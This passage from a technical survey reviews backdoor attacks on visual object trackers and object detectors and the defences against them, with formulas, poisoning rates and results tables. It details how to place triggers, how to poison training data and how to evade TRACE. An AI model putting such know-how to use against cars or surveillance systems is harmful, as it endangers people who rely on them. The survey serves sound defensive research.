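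For SiamRPN++, a widely used tracker, the template is a square with sides of

√((w + (w + h)/2) · (h + (w + h)/2))

where w and h are the width and height of the target's box. A woman who fills a box of 100 by 200 pixels gets a template 296 pixels wide, and the search region is twice as wide, at 592 pixels. If the predicted box drifts so far that she is outside the search region, the tracker has no direct way to find her again.

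### A trigger in the first frame

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, planted what they believe was the first backdoor in a visual object tracker. They assumed that the attacker controls training. They first tried flipping the labels of candidate boxes, so that boxes on a triggered target counted as background. This worked on SiamFC, an older tracker, but hardly at all on the newer SiamFC++, because the network's features for triggered and clean frames remained too similar.

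Their main attack therefore pushes those features apart. It alternates between minimising the ordinary tracking loss and maximising

L_f = d(b(x), b(G(x))) + d(b(z), b(G(z)))

Here x is the search region, z is the template, b extracts the features, G adds the trigger and d is the sum of absolute differences. They applied this to 10% of the training samples.

The trigger is a black-and-white square covering 1% of the search area. For the woman in the example, it would be 59 pixels wide, more than half her width. The table shows precision on OTB100, a set of 100 test videos, with digital triggers. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box is close to the true centre, usually within 20 pixels.

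| Tracker | Clean model, trigger in first frame | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger in first frame | Backdoored, trigger in first 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 72.4% | 76.0% | 11.1% | 7.9% |
| SiamRPN++ | 82.8% | 78.9% | 19.8% | 9.2% |
| SiamFC++ | 80.9% | 84.0% | 25.5% | 16.3% |

The trigger only has to appear in one frame, the one from which the tracker takes its template. A template that contains the trigger has features unlike those of the real target, and the tracker keeps using it after the trigger has gone. However, the attacker has to show the trigger when an operator or a detector selects the target, because the template will be clean if the trigger appears later.

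The backdoor sometimes damaged ordinary tracking as well. Li and colleagues also report AUC, which measures how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. On GOT10K, another set of test videos, the backdoored SiamRPN++ had an AUC of 54.2 without a trigger, compared with 67.4 for a clean model, a drop that a customer could easily notice.

For the physical test, they attached a printed trigger to an iPad and to a person and filmed each with a phone. The backdoored SiamFC++ drew boxes much smaller than the target in both videos and ended up following the wrong object in the iPad video. They give example frames but no success rates. They describe both as one-frame attacks, but the trigger presumably stayed in view, so the videos don't show that one frame is enough with a real camera.

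### BadTrack

In *BadTrack* (2023), Huang, Yu and colleagues planted a backdoor in an object tracker by poisoning only the training data. During training, everything in the search region outside the target serves as an example of background. They pasted a small chessboard into that area in 10% of the frames and left every box correct. The attack on detectors that pastes squares of noise onto the background uses the same principle.

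The chessboard's position matters because the training program crops each frame. A chessboard outside the search region never reaches the network, and one on the target would train the tracker to treat the pattern as part of the target. Huang and colleagues placed it above, below, left or right of the target, halfway between the edges of the template and the search region. In the example, the chessboard is 222 pixels from the woman's centre and 21 pixels wide, which is 15% of the square root of her box's area.

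They also tried a version with false annotations, in which they put the chessboard on the target and shifted the box away from it. When testing both versions, they left the first frame clean and pasted the trigger onto the target in every later frame. The table gives AUC on LaSOT, a set of long videos.

| Tracker | Clean model, trigger | Correct boxes, no trigger | Correct boxes, trigger | Shifted boxes, no trigger | Shifted boxes, trigger |
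|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 44.8 | 49.3 | 19.5 | 46.9 | 7.2 |
| OSTrack | 67.5 | 68.9 | 17.5 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| DiMP | 54.7 | 54.4 | 49.6 | Not given | Not given |

OSTrack is a transformer that processes the template and the search region together. The false boxes had almost no effect on it, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its use of the whole search region. DiMP keeps updating its model of the target during the video. It does not crop frames in the same way, and it also loses little accuracy under attack.

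How strong the attack looks depends on the metric. On VOT2018, a benchmark that restarts the tracker whenever it loses the target, accuracy for SiamRPN++ with correct boxes fell only from 0.60 to 0.52, because accuracy counts only frames where tracking succeeds, but the benchmark's failure score rose from 0.27 to 1.94.

Once the trigger disappears, the tracker often finds the target again if the target is still inside the search region. Putting the trigger on every second frame was much less effective than using it on every frame. This is a serious weakness in front of a real camera, where the trigger may be blurred or turned away some of the time. Even with the trigger in view, the tracker sometimes follows the half of the target that the chessboard doesn't cover, and against a plain background it may not lose the target at all. All these tests used digital triggers.

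Huang and colleagues conclude that their version with shifted boxes is better overall than the few-shot attack. Their version does far less damage to ordinary tracking and needs no control of training. But their figures for the few-shot attack on GOT10K are identical to the earlier results with a trigger in only the first 10% of frames, whereas *BadTrack* used a trigger in every frame except the first. The few-shot attack therefore lowered tracking accuracy by a similar amount with far fewer triggered frames.

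### Tracking backdoors in 2025 and 2026

Later attacks try to control where the tracker places its box instead of just making it lose the target. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, train the tracker to follow the trigger pattern, which lets the attacker change the size and path of the predicted box. They compared poisoning random frames with poisoning whole videos. When the annotations were correct and the aim was to shrink the box, poisoning random frames had almost no effect on SiamFC++ on GOT10K, with a size ratio of 1.00, while poisoning whole videos gave a ratio of 0.73.

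This is probably because a tracker trains on pairs of frames from the same video. If an attacker poisons 10% of frames at random, both frames in a pair contain the pattern only 1% of the time, compared with 10% of the time if the attacker poisons every frame in 10% of the videos.

*TSBA* (Zhang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) also poisons only the data, but puts triggers on both the target and the background. It reports success against trackers that use information from earlier frames, although *BadTrack* had suggested that using this information might protect a tracker.

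Two other attacks target multi-object trackers. In *Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking via suppressed feature learning*, Zhang and Lang (2026) choose which frames to poison based on the motion between them. Their attack works on trackers with a separate detector and on networks that detect and track together. It computes a different trigger for each image, which would be hard to reproduce on a real object. *Towards Robust Dual-Trigger Physical Backdoor Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking* comes closer to a practical attack. It uses one trigger to make objects disappear and another to change the size of their boxes, and reports that the attacks substantially reduced tracking performance in digital and physical tests.

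### What tests on recorded video leave out

Video tests of backdoored detectors usually measure the percentage of frames in which the attack works. Ma and colleagues did this with a T-shirt and Zhao and colleagues with an umbrella, while Doan and colleagues published videos from cars and drones. This percentage doesn't show the longest run of consecutive detections or misses, which determines whether a tracker starts or deletes a track. Researchers could calculate the longest runs from the frames they already have.

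Several cameras may be harder to fool than one. If two cameras face each other, a print on the front of a shirt is visible to only one of them, and the other detects the wearer. But an umbrella overhead is visible to both, so a second camera running the same backdoored detector would add little protection.

The effect also depends on how the system uses detections. Suppose a backdoor hides an intruder in 98% of frames, again independently. A recorder that saves a clip after any single detection has a 70% chance of starting within two seconds. An alarm that needs three detections in a row would take about 71 minutes on average to go off.

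A recorded clip doesn't change in response to the detector's output. A real car that brakes after one early detection approaches more slowly, which gives its detector more frames at a distance where the trigger may be too small to work. A security camera that turns to follow people could lose sight of the person wearing the trigger after the detector misses them a few times, and then even a detector without a backdoor couldn't find them.

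## One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors compared

The same poisoned images can plant a strong backdoor in one detector and almost none in another. Images of the T-shirt worked on YOLO but mostly failed on Faster R-CNN, whereas digital triggers hid more people from Faster R-CNN than from YOLOv3. In the 2026 re-tests, a transformer was the easiest target. Most of these differences disappear when the attacker controls training.

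### Where the T-shirt failed

Ma and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on the shirt images that had worked on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet. Those three detectors missed the wearer in 98% to 99% of frames on average, while Faster R-CNN did so in only 14%. Two videos of a car park ramp, with miss rates of 89% and 81%, account for most of that 14%. The other 14 videos, one of which shows the same ramp, average about 4%.

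Poisoned data alone can backdoor a two-stage detector, as BadNets showed by relabelling stop signs on Faster R-CNN. Ma and colleagues later concluded, in 2022, that it cannot, but in the 2025 version of their paper they call two-stage detectors less vulnerable.

Their explanation is that the proposal stage seldom picks the erased person as a background example. Suppose 20 anchors fit a person closely. If she has a box, training uses all 20 on every pass through the data. If she has none, roughly 240 background examples are drawn from those 20 anchors and about 6,000 others, so each has a 4% chance of being picked and on average fewer than one of the 20 is used. The detector therefore trains on her as background about 1/25 as often as it would train on her as a person.

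### Two changes to training

To overcome this, Ma and colleagues left the wearer's box in the annotations and used it during training to find anchors that overlap the wearer with an IoU above 0.7. These anchors would normally count as "object", but Ma and colleagues relabelled them as background, which guarantees the proposal stage a supply of examples.

They also added a loss term for the poisoned images:

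L_f = average of SmoothL1(F(x), F(x_mask))

Here x is an image of the wearer, x_mask is the same image with a plain block (grey, for example) covering the wearer, and F extracts the features that both stages use. SmoothL1 measures the difference between the features of the two images. Minimising it gives a person in the shirt features similar to those of a blank rectangle, and the rest of the network works from these features.

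With both changes and the same poisoned images, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in an average of 94% of frames, and in at least 83% of the frames in every video. Its mAP on clean images stayed at 79.8. An attacker must control training to make either change.

Ma and colleagues tested the two changes only together, so the result doesn't prove that sampling was the obstacle. The extra loss alone might have been enough.

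### BadDet points the other way

Chan and colleagues also poisoned only the training data, but their chessboard trigger hid more people from Faster R-CNN than from YOLOv3 on both datasets (80% versus 57% on COCO).

The amount of poisoned data may explain much of the conflict. Chan and colleagues altered 20% of the images instead of 3%, and erased every person in them. An image with five erased people is five times as likely to contribute one to the background samples as an image with a single erased person. Chan and colleagues also used the same block of pixels as the trigger every time, whereas a shirt looks different as it creases and turns.

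Neither study isolates the effect of the number of stages. Chan and colleagues used VGG-16 as the feature extractor for Faster R-CNN and Darknet-53 for YOLOv3. Ma and colleagues used inputs 416 pixels wide for YOLO, 512 for CenterNet and 600 for Faster R-CNN. Their YOLO models were pretrained to detect objects on COCO, which might have helped the attack, but CenterNet was pretrained only to classify images and was just as easy to backdoor.

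### The same attacks on three designs

Dunnett and colleagues provide the best comparison because they ran several disappearance attacks on three detectors with the same dataset, test trigger and scoring. The table shows the share of COCO objects hidden by a digital trigger and the mAP lost on clean images. Without a backdoor, FCOS has an mAP of 39.2, Faster R-CNN 37.0 and DINO 50.4.

| Attack | FCOS: hidden | mAP lost | Faster R-CNN: hidden | mAP lost | DINO: hidden | mAP lost |
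|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-size boxes | 28.7% | 1.6 | 44.4% | 16.6 | 97.9% | 8.8 |
| Deleted boxes | 35.1% | 1.9 | 39.7% | 0.5 | 97.4% | 12.4 |
| Noise squares of varied size on the background | 55.2% | 3.7 | 61.9% | 1.9 | 79.9% | 11.9 |
| BadDet+ (training penalty) | 97.0% | 1.2 | 98.5% | 0.9 | 97.6% | 6.0 |

The upper three attacks need only poisoned data, and all three worked best on the transformer, DINO, and worst on the one-stage FCOS. The two-stage detector came in between, so its proposal stage gave it no special protection here. But when the noise squares had a fixed size in training, DINO was the hardest of the three to attack, at 32%.

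With the BadDet+ penalty, the three designs are within two points of each other. Lu and colleagues found something similar in 2025 with an attack that also assumes control of training. Their trigger for hiding every object worked at least 95% of the time on Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLOv3.

DINO loses much more accuracy than the other detectors in nearly every row. This damage may make it miss more objects with or without a trigger, but not enough to account for a rate of 97%, because even the worst-damaged DINO in the table scores about as well on clean images as a clean FCOS.

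Dunnett and colleagues planted BadDet+ by fine-tuning an already trained detector at a tenth of the usual learning rate, but describe the standard training configuration for the other attacks, so the comparison is not perfectly even. Starting from a trained detector may partly explain why BadDet+'s losses on FCOS and Faster R-CNN are small.

### YOLOv5 and traffic signs

The COCO tests did not include a YOLO model, but the traffic-sign tests did include YOLOv5. The table shows the results with digital triggers at random positions on the signs.

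| Detector | mAP without a backdoor | Deleted boxes: hidden | mAP lost | BadDet+: hidden | mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 58.5 | 27.5% | 4.6 | 83.7% | 3.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3 | 3.9% | 4.6 | 89.4% | 1.6 |
| DINO | 59.3 | 87.2% | 3.3 | 92.3% | 5.0 |
| YOLOv5 | 60.9 | 17.3% | 6.8 | 87.1% | 6.1 |

As with the T-shirt, Faster R-CNN is very resistant to poisoned data. But YOLOv5 resists too, so the T-shirt's success on older YOLO models doesn't show that one-stage detectors are easy targets in general. The trigger's position matters as much as the detector's design here. When the position was fixed, deleting the bounding boxes hid 65% of signs from YOLOv5.

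The form of the false annotation can also reverse the ranking of the detectors. Zero-size boxes worked well on DINO with COCO, but they hid only 8% of signs from DINO when the triggers were at random positions, compared with 33% from FCOS.

An attacker who controls training still has to adjust the attack to the detector's design. When Dunnett and colleagues varied the penalty weight from 0.001 to 10 in tests on signs, FCOS and DINO gave stable results. On YOLOv5, weights above 0.01 upset the balance between attack success and clean accuracy, and Faster R-CNN was also sensitive to the weight. Dunnett and colleagues think this is because YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN use cross-entropy losses instead of focal loss.

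### Possible reasons for the differences

None of the proposed explanations has a test that changes one part of a detector and leaves the rest alone.

Background sampling is the explanation closest to having been tested, because Ma and colleagues changed it, though together with the extra loss. It explains why a few hundred shirt images had so little effect on Faster R-CNN, but it can't explain the resistance of FCOS and YOLOv5, which train on all their background predictions at every pass.

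The proposal stage might also help or hurt the attacker because it filters regions. If it rejects a person, that person never reaches the second stage, so a backdoor only has to work at one of the two stages. However, the second stage learns only from the regions it receives. No study reports which stage loses the hidden person, but a researcher could check by counting the proposals on the person wearing the trigger.

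A third explanation concerns the one-to-one matching in DETR and its relatives. Liu and colleagues write the cost of pairing a prediction with an annotated object as

C = λ_cls · L_cls + λ_1 · ‖b̂ − b‖₁ + λ_IoU · (1 − IoU(b̂, b))

where L_cls is the error in the class, b̂ is the predicted box, b is the annotated one, and the λ values are weights. If an attacker deletes a person's box, the prediction on that person becomes a "no object" example. With only 100 predictions per image, it is a noticeable part of DETR's background error. In FCOS or Faster R-CNN, it would be one of thousands.

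This fits DINO's results with deleted boxes. But Dunnett and colleagues also count YOLOv5 as a one-to-one design, and deleting boxes at random trigger positions hid five times as many signs from DINO as from YOLOv5. YOLOv5 may behave differently because its public training code actually assigns an object to several anchors and neighbouring grid cells. The older DETR doesn't fit the pattern well either, since it was the hardest of four detectors to attack in the original test of the noise squares.

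The matching cost may also explain why zero-size boxes failed on signs, though this too is conjecture. For an object that fills 30% of the image's width and height, the correct box differs from a zero-size one by 0.6 in the middle term. Another prediction may then have a lower matching cost, so the correct one would be assigned "no object". For a sign that fills 3% of each dimension, the difference is only 0.06, so the correct prediction probably keeps its match and the class "sign".

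YOLOv10 and YOLO26 each train a one-to-one and a one-to-many matching head side by side in a single network. A researcher could poison one model and compare the two heads' outputs to test whether the matching method affects the backdoor.

Attention is the least supported explanation. It could spread a trigger's influence across the image, but the corner patch on DETR rarely worked elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues did not run the same test on a detector without attention. Chan and colleagues' global attack also worked on Faster R-CNN, so a trigger can work at a distance without attention.

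### Model size and newer versions of YOLO

A detector's size may matter as well as its design. In *ShrinkBox*, Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) trained 54 backdoored detectors, using three sizes each of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 at nine poisoning rates. Their attack shrinks a car's box so that a driver-assistance system overestimates the car's distance. They pasted a patch onto cars in KITTI's street scenes and reduced each annotated box to the size it would be if the car were 5 metres further away.

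With 1% of the eligible cars poisoned, about 148 cars, the attack worked 31% of the time on the smallest YOLOv10 and 87% on the medium one. At 2%, the rates for the three sizes of YOLOv9 were 82%, 88% and 92%. At 20%, the three rates were almost identical. Shahzad and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more capacity to learn rare associations, which would matter most when few cars are poisoned.

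The reported success rate is somewhat too high because it is calculated only over predicted boxes that have an IoU of at least 0.6 with the shrunken box. If a car's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, a correct box around a car closer than about 17 metres fails this test, so the failed attack is not counted. The effect of size is still credible because the distance estimates agree with it. With the smallest YOLOv10 at 1%, the average distance error rose only from 1.7 to 2.6 metres, but it reached at least 5 metres for detectors with success rates of 95% or more.

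These results also make it harder to attribute DINO's weakness on COCO to attention or matching. DINO was by far the most accurate of the three detectors there, and a stronger network might learn the trigger better. On traffic signs, though, the four clean detectors score within six points of each other, and their resistance to deleted boxes still ranges from 4% to 87%.

Removing anchors, as YOLOv8 does, or NMS, as YOLOv10 does, gives no clear protection. YOLOv8 also predicts classes and boxes in separate branches, yet the umbrella backdoor of Zhao and colleagues worked almost as well on it as on YOLOv3. Planting the backdoor took 15 passes through the data for YOLOv8 and 10 for YOLOv3.

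### Detectors that take class names as text

An open-vocabulary detector lets the user type the names of the classes to detect, such as "cat" and "horse", instead of using a fixed list. It compares features of the image with features of the words. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2025) planted what they believe are the first backdoors in such detectors. One of the detectors they attacked was Grounding DINO, which extends DINO with text input.

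The attacker is a contractor who adapts the detector to a customer's small dataset. The contractor freezes the original weights and trains only about 0.2 million added parameters, most of them in vectors fed into the image and text halves of the network. Fine-tuning the detector itself would change at least 21 million parameters. The contractor also optimises the trigger, a patch that starts at 20% of the object's width and height and later shrinks to 10%.

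With digital triggers, relabelling succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on six datasets. Some of the relabelled objects probably kept their true label as well. On pictures of mushrooms, every triggered object received the false label, but mAP against the true labels fell only from 90 to 82.

Raj and Arora tested which half of the network matters more to the attack. On pictures of vehicles, the attack succeeded 8% of the time when they trained only the text vectors, 64% when they trained only the image vectors, and 79% when they trained both. The larger effect of the image vectors makes sense, because the trigger appears in the image.

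The disappearance results are harder to interpret. The success rate was 100% on five datasets and 90% on the sixth. But the text-only version also scored 100% on vehicles, even though its average precision for the attacked class, "bus", was 78.6 both with and without the trigger. Raj and Arora warn that a detector can get a perfect score by suppressing a class all the time. If every bus scores below 0.5, they all count as hidden, even without a trigger. In the full attack, the trigger lowered average precision from 83.5 to 6.8 on vehicles, but only from 39.8 to 35.2 on aerial drone images.

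When a detector takes typed class names, the backdoor also depends on their wording. The relabelling attack on vehicles worked 79% of the time when the user typed "Bus", 71% with "Buses" and only 4% with "A Bus".

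## Finding and removing backdoors in detectors

Some defences check each image while the detector is running, some inspect a finished detector before use, and others retrain it to remove the backdoor. They target backdoors that got past preventive measures, such as shrinking training images in two steps to destroy hidden pictures. The best recent methods flag or block many attacks that use digital triggers, but each handles some attacks badly, and retraining on clean images often leaves a usable backdoor.

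### Why defences for image classifiers do not transfer

A classifier makes one prediction per image, so a defender can disturb the image and see whether the prediction changes. A detector returns many boxes, and a trigger may affect only one of them. STRIP, a defence for classifiers, blends clean images into a suspicious one and measures how uncertain the prediction becomes. If the suspicious image contains a trigger, a backdoored classifier's prediction stays unusually certain because the trigger outweighs everything else. Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP to Faster R-CNN by averaging the uncertainty over all boxes. With the false alarm rate set to 5%, the adapted version missed at least 30% of triggered images. Averaging is probably part of the problem, since one triggered box among seven has only a seventh of the weight.

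Backdoors that hide objects are even harder to find than those that relabel them. When a sticker makes the detector miss a stop sign, the defender has no box to examine, and the output looks the same as it would for a street without a sign. A sticker that turns the stop sign into a speed-limit sign at least leaves a "speed limit" box to examine.

Chan and colleagues also tried a method that judges whole models by their responses to single-pixel changes. It classified 17 of 30 detectors correctly, little better than guessing, as half of the 30 were clean. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted four classifier defences to Faster R-CNN on COCO. The defences' average AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5.

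### Detector Cleanse: blending each box with other objects

Chan and colleagues designed Detector Cleanse (2022) to examine boxes one at a time. It blends the contents of each box with 100 crops of clean objects in turn and averages the entropy of the resulting class probabilities. A real car blended with dogs and chairs should give mixed predictions. A box caused by a trigger keeps the attacker's class whatever the blend, so its entropy is unusually low. A disappearance trigger weakens the true class and evens out the probabilities, which makes the entropy unusually high. The method flags an image if any box has an average entropy outside the range

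m − Δ to m + Δ

where m is the typical value for clean boxes (0.51 in the tests) and Δ is about two standard deviations. The defender needs the class probabilities and some clean crops, which can come from another dataset.

The test used Faster R-CNN with 500 clean VOC images and 500 VOC images with digital triggers. The table gives the results for Δ = 0.3.

| Attack | Accuracy | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
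|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 91.0% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Regional misclassification | 88.6% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Disappearance | 87.3% | 7.7% | 5.0% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the two error rates are probably shares of all 1,000 images. In that case the method missed 8% to 15% of the triggered images and flagged about 10% of the clean ones. On clean video at 30 frames a second, it would then raise about three false alarms every second.

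Crowded scenes should cause more false alarms, because a single unusual box is enough to flag an image. In a normal distribution, 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the boxes are independent, a clean image with 20 boxes has a 61% chance of being flagged.

Chan and colleagues attribute the disappearance attacks that Detector Cleanse missed to triggers that failed to lower the person's score. Those misses do little harm, because the detector still finds the person. A stronger attack that left not even a low-scoring box would be more worrying, because Detector Cleanse would have nothing to blend.

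Zhang and colleagues criticise the method for assuming that the defender knows how the attack behaves. In their tests on COCO, its AUROC averaged only 0.63 to 0.66, depending on the detector. COCO's busier images may partly explain why these scores are lower than the 2022 results.

### TRACE: changing the background

Zhang and colleagues' method, TRACE, uses the fact that detectors rely partly on context. A detector's confidence in a banana among green leaves may fall when the background changes, but its confidence in a trigger hardly changes.

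TRACE blends 30 background pictures faintly into the image, one at a time, and calculates the variance of each object's confidence. The lowest variance is the image's contextual score, V_context. Some ordinary objects, such as stop signs, are also recognisable against any background, so TRACE ignores objects that closely resemble a reference picture of their class.

This cannot reveal a hidden object, which has no confidence score to track. TRACE therefore pastes small stop signs into the image at random positions, in 50 rounds. On a clean image, the detector recognises them almost anywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, the pasted sign loses confidence too, and when it covers the trigger, the hidden object can reappear. The variance of these effects across positions is V_focal. The final score is

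σ(V_focal) − σ(V_context)

where σ is the sigmoid function, and TRACE flags the image if the score is above a threshold γ. Because σ rises steadily, setting γ to 0 simply means flagging every image in which V_focal is larger than V_context.

The defender needs the detector's boxes and scores, plus some public pictures, but not the training data or weights. Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks on 63 backdoored detectors. The table shows AUROC for YOLOv5 on COCO.

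| Attack | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Disappearance | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Regional misclassification | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Global misclassification | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Untargeted disappearance | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Two ordinary objects together | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| *Detector Collapse* (disappearance version) | 0.97 | 0.73 |

TRACE's average on COCO was lower for Faster R-CNN (0.85) and DETR (0.82). On all three detectors, TRACE did worst or nearly worst when the trigger was a pair of ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella. A pair has no uniform pattern for the detector to memorise, so the detector's confidence probably varies more.

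The method also needs about 80 extra runs of the detector for every image. At 30 frames a second, that is about 2,400 extra runs a second, which a car's computer could not handle without much more hardware.

An attacker who knows about TRACE can train the detector to show the same variances with and without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tried this and conclude that TRACE resists it, because evasion lowers the attack's success. But the drop in success was modest. With a weak evasion term, the disappearance attack hid 89% of objects and TRACE had an AUROC of 0.85. With a stronger one, the attack still hid 75%, and TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.58. An attacker who controls training would probably accept hiding fewer objects to make TRACE less effective.

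### ODPure: repairing the image

Flagging an image doesn't tell a car what to do next. If it discards every frame with a trigger in view, the attacker has blinded it anyway. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, try to remove the trigger's effect and keep the image in use. Their method has four steps:

1. It makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, at three strengths.
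2. A public image-restoration model repairs each copy. It tends to rebuild ordinary objects but not a damaged trigger.
3. The detector runs on every repaired copy.
4. Boxes of the same class that lie close together form a cluster. The method keeps the highest-scoring box from each cluster and discards boxes without enough neighbours.

The distance between two boxes is

D = (1 − IoU) + d

where d is the distance between their centres as a fraction of the image size. Two boxes on the woman at the kerb, 20 pixels apart in an image 640 pixels wide, have an IoU of 0.67 and a D of about 0.36. That is below the limit of 0.5, so they count as neighbours. A cluster needs about ten boxes, so a hidden person can return if the detector finds her in fewer than a quarter of the copies. The same low limit lets a phantom stay if it survives in ten.

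The defender needs only the restoration model and the ability to run the detector. The table shows attack success on COCO. Without the defence, the attacks succeeded 76% to almost 100% of the time across all three triggers.

| Attack | Detector | Chessboard | Poké Ball picture | White patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | YOLOv5 | 1.5% | 31.1% | 62.3% |
| Misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 16.3% | 34.9% | 70.9% |
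| Disappearance | YOLOv5 | 25.4% | 26.2% | 56.4% |
| Disappearance | Faster R-CNN | 28.0% | 21.3% | 38.5% |
| Generation | YOLOv5 | 0% | 29.2% | 57.0% |
| Generation | Faster R-CNN | 0% | 12.0% | 51.2% |

The generation rows give the fairest comparison because all three triggers in them measure 15 by 15 pixels. The chessboard stops working entirely, but a plain white patch still produces a false detection more than half the time. Blur and noise barely change a patch without texture, and the restoration model may rebuild it as part of the scene. Zeng and colleagues write that the defence reduces the white patch's success by over 60%, but their results show reductions of 22% to 56%. The blue square of BadDet+ is also a plain patch, so ODPure might be less effective against it, though nobody has tested this.

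ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, mostly for restoration. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels over 200 metres in that time, so the method suits offline checks for now. Zeng and colleagues expect faster restoration models to help. Using fewer copies might help too. A single blurred and restored copy reduced the disappearance attack's success rate on COCO from 99.9% to 30.0%, compared with 25.4% for all 45 copies. But the most effective kind of damage depends on the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. Restoration can't be skipped, because the attack still worked 94.5% of the time without it.

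Cleaning methods that need less computation do not work well either. Dunnett and colleagues compressed images as JPEG files before passing them to detectors with the BadDet+ backdoor. At the compression setting that worked best against relabelling, more than 60% of objects with the trigger still received the false label. No setting greatly weakened the attack without also lowering accuracy on clean images.

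### Searching for a trigger before deployment

A buyer may prefer to test the detector once, before installing it. Trigger inversion works backwards from the attack. The defender takes clean images and uses gradient descent to look for a small pattern that makes the detector misbehave on many of them. If a small pattern has a large, consistent effect, the detector probably has a backdoor. In general form, the search minimises

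Σ w_i · L(box i with pattern t, attacker's goal)

over the pattern t, where w_i is the weight given to box i. Earlier methods treated all boxes equally. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Django*, observed that a trigger affects some boxes much more than others, so boxes that barely respond can mislead the search. Django gives more weight to the vulnerable ones. It also narrows down the likely classes first, which saves time on datasets with many classes.

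Shen and colleagues tested their method on 168 models, covering three datasets, three detector designs and two kinds of attack. They report up to 38% better accuracy than six earlier methods, with about a tenth of the computation.

*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) narrows the search further by looking for triggers only near existing objects, assuming that a distant trigger has no consistent effect. It also varies the pattern's shape by moving the four corners of a polygon, because a backdoor trained on a triangle may not respond to a square. On a set of detectors from the US government's TrojAI programme, it had an AUROC of 0.926 and took about seven minutes per model. Both methods need the detector's weights and sample images.

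In August 2026, Wang and colleagues re-tested ODSCAN on attacks that affect a whole scene: global misclassification and the two versions of *Detector Collapse*. ODSCAN classified every backdoored model as clean. These attacks violate its assumptions, since the trigger can be far from the objects and there may be no single class under attack. ODSCAN also searched for a solid-colour patch, which cannot reproduce a chessboard. Running the search for 100 steps instead of 30 made no difference. The result shows how much trigger inversion depends on guessing the kind of trigger correctly. It is weaker evidence about attacks on single objects, which Cheng, Shen and colleagues designed ODSCAN to detect.

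### Counting predictions before NMS

Wang and colleagues' own method, DistScan, doesn't look for a trigger. It relies on the shift that a backdoor causes in the detector's raw predictions on clean images. The defender collects all predictions before NMS with a score of at least 0.0005, counts them by class and compares the resulting shares P with the class shares Q in the training data. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

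JS = ½ Σ p_c · log(p_c / m_c) + ½ Σ q_c · log(q_c / m_c)

where m_c is the average of p_c and q_c, and the sums run over all classes. It is zero if the shares are identical. If 30% of training objects are people but 45% of the predictions are, and all other classes count as one, the divergence is 0.012. DistScan flags the detector if the value exceeds a threshold.

The table gives the share of Faster R-CNN models that each method correctly classified as clean or backdoored on VOC and COCO. Half of the models in each test were clean, so 50% is no better than guessing. Module inconsistency is a method for two-stage detectors.

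| Attack | DistScan | Module inconsistency | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE (false boxes) | 97%, 92% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| BLINDING (missed objects) | 100%, 94% | 89%, 78% | 50%, 50% |
| Global misclassification | 92%, 100% | 86%, 58% | 50%, 50% |

On YOLOv5, DistScan was right 92% to 100% of the time. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the models they were testing. Each test also had only 18 clean models, so even if none of them raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

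The settings matter a lot for Faster R-CNN. The model needs cropped pictures of single objects because its second stage learns from cropped regions. With whole images, average accuracy on VOC fell from 96% to 68%. Raising the score limit from 0.0005 to 0.001 had a similar effect on COCO.

Attacks on single objects are harder to catch this way. Wang and colleagues added tests with generation, regional misclassification and disappearance attacks, and with YOLOv8 and DETR. The method's average AUROC in the new tests was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for module inconsistency and 0.58 for ODSCAN. A backdoor that hides only people in one kind of shirt might shift the class shares even less.

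DistScan doesn't need the detector's weights, but it does need the raw predictions, which online services rarely provide, and accurate class counts for the training data. A dishonest contractor could supply counts that match the backdoored detector. If an owner unknowingly trained on poisoned data and takes the counts from its annotations, they include the false "person" labels, and part of the shift may disappear.

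### When the two stages disagree

*Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, Liang and Li, 2024) treats disagreement between the two stages of Faster R-CNN as a sign of a backdoor. The method averages this disagreement over all proposals and flags the detector if the average is too high. It assumes that the backdoor is mainly in one stage, so a repair can target that stage. Dunnett and colleagues describe it as the only repair method designed for detectors. It uses only clean data, but it cannot work on detectors without a proposal stage, such as YOLO or DETR.

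The 2026 re-test covered its detection step only. On COCO with global misclassification, it wrongly flagged two thirds of the clean models. Against SPONGE its AUROC was 0.00, meaning that every backdoored model looked more consistent than every clean one. Wang and colleagues explain that SPONGE corrupts both modules together, so the two are no longer inconsistent with each other. A defender who also flagged unusually consistent detectors would have caught all of the SPONGE models, but would have to know in advance that high consistency can indicate a backdoor.

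### Fine-tuning on clean images

A defender can also fine-tune the trained detector on clean images to try to stop it responding to the trigger. This method works with any detector design. The table lists Chan and colleagues' attack success rates on COCO before fine-tuning and on VOC after it.

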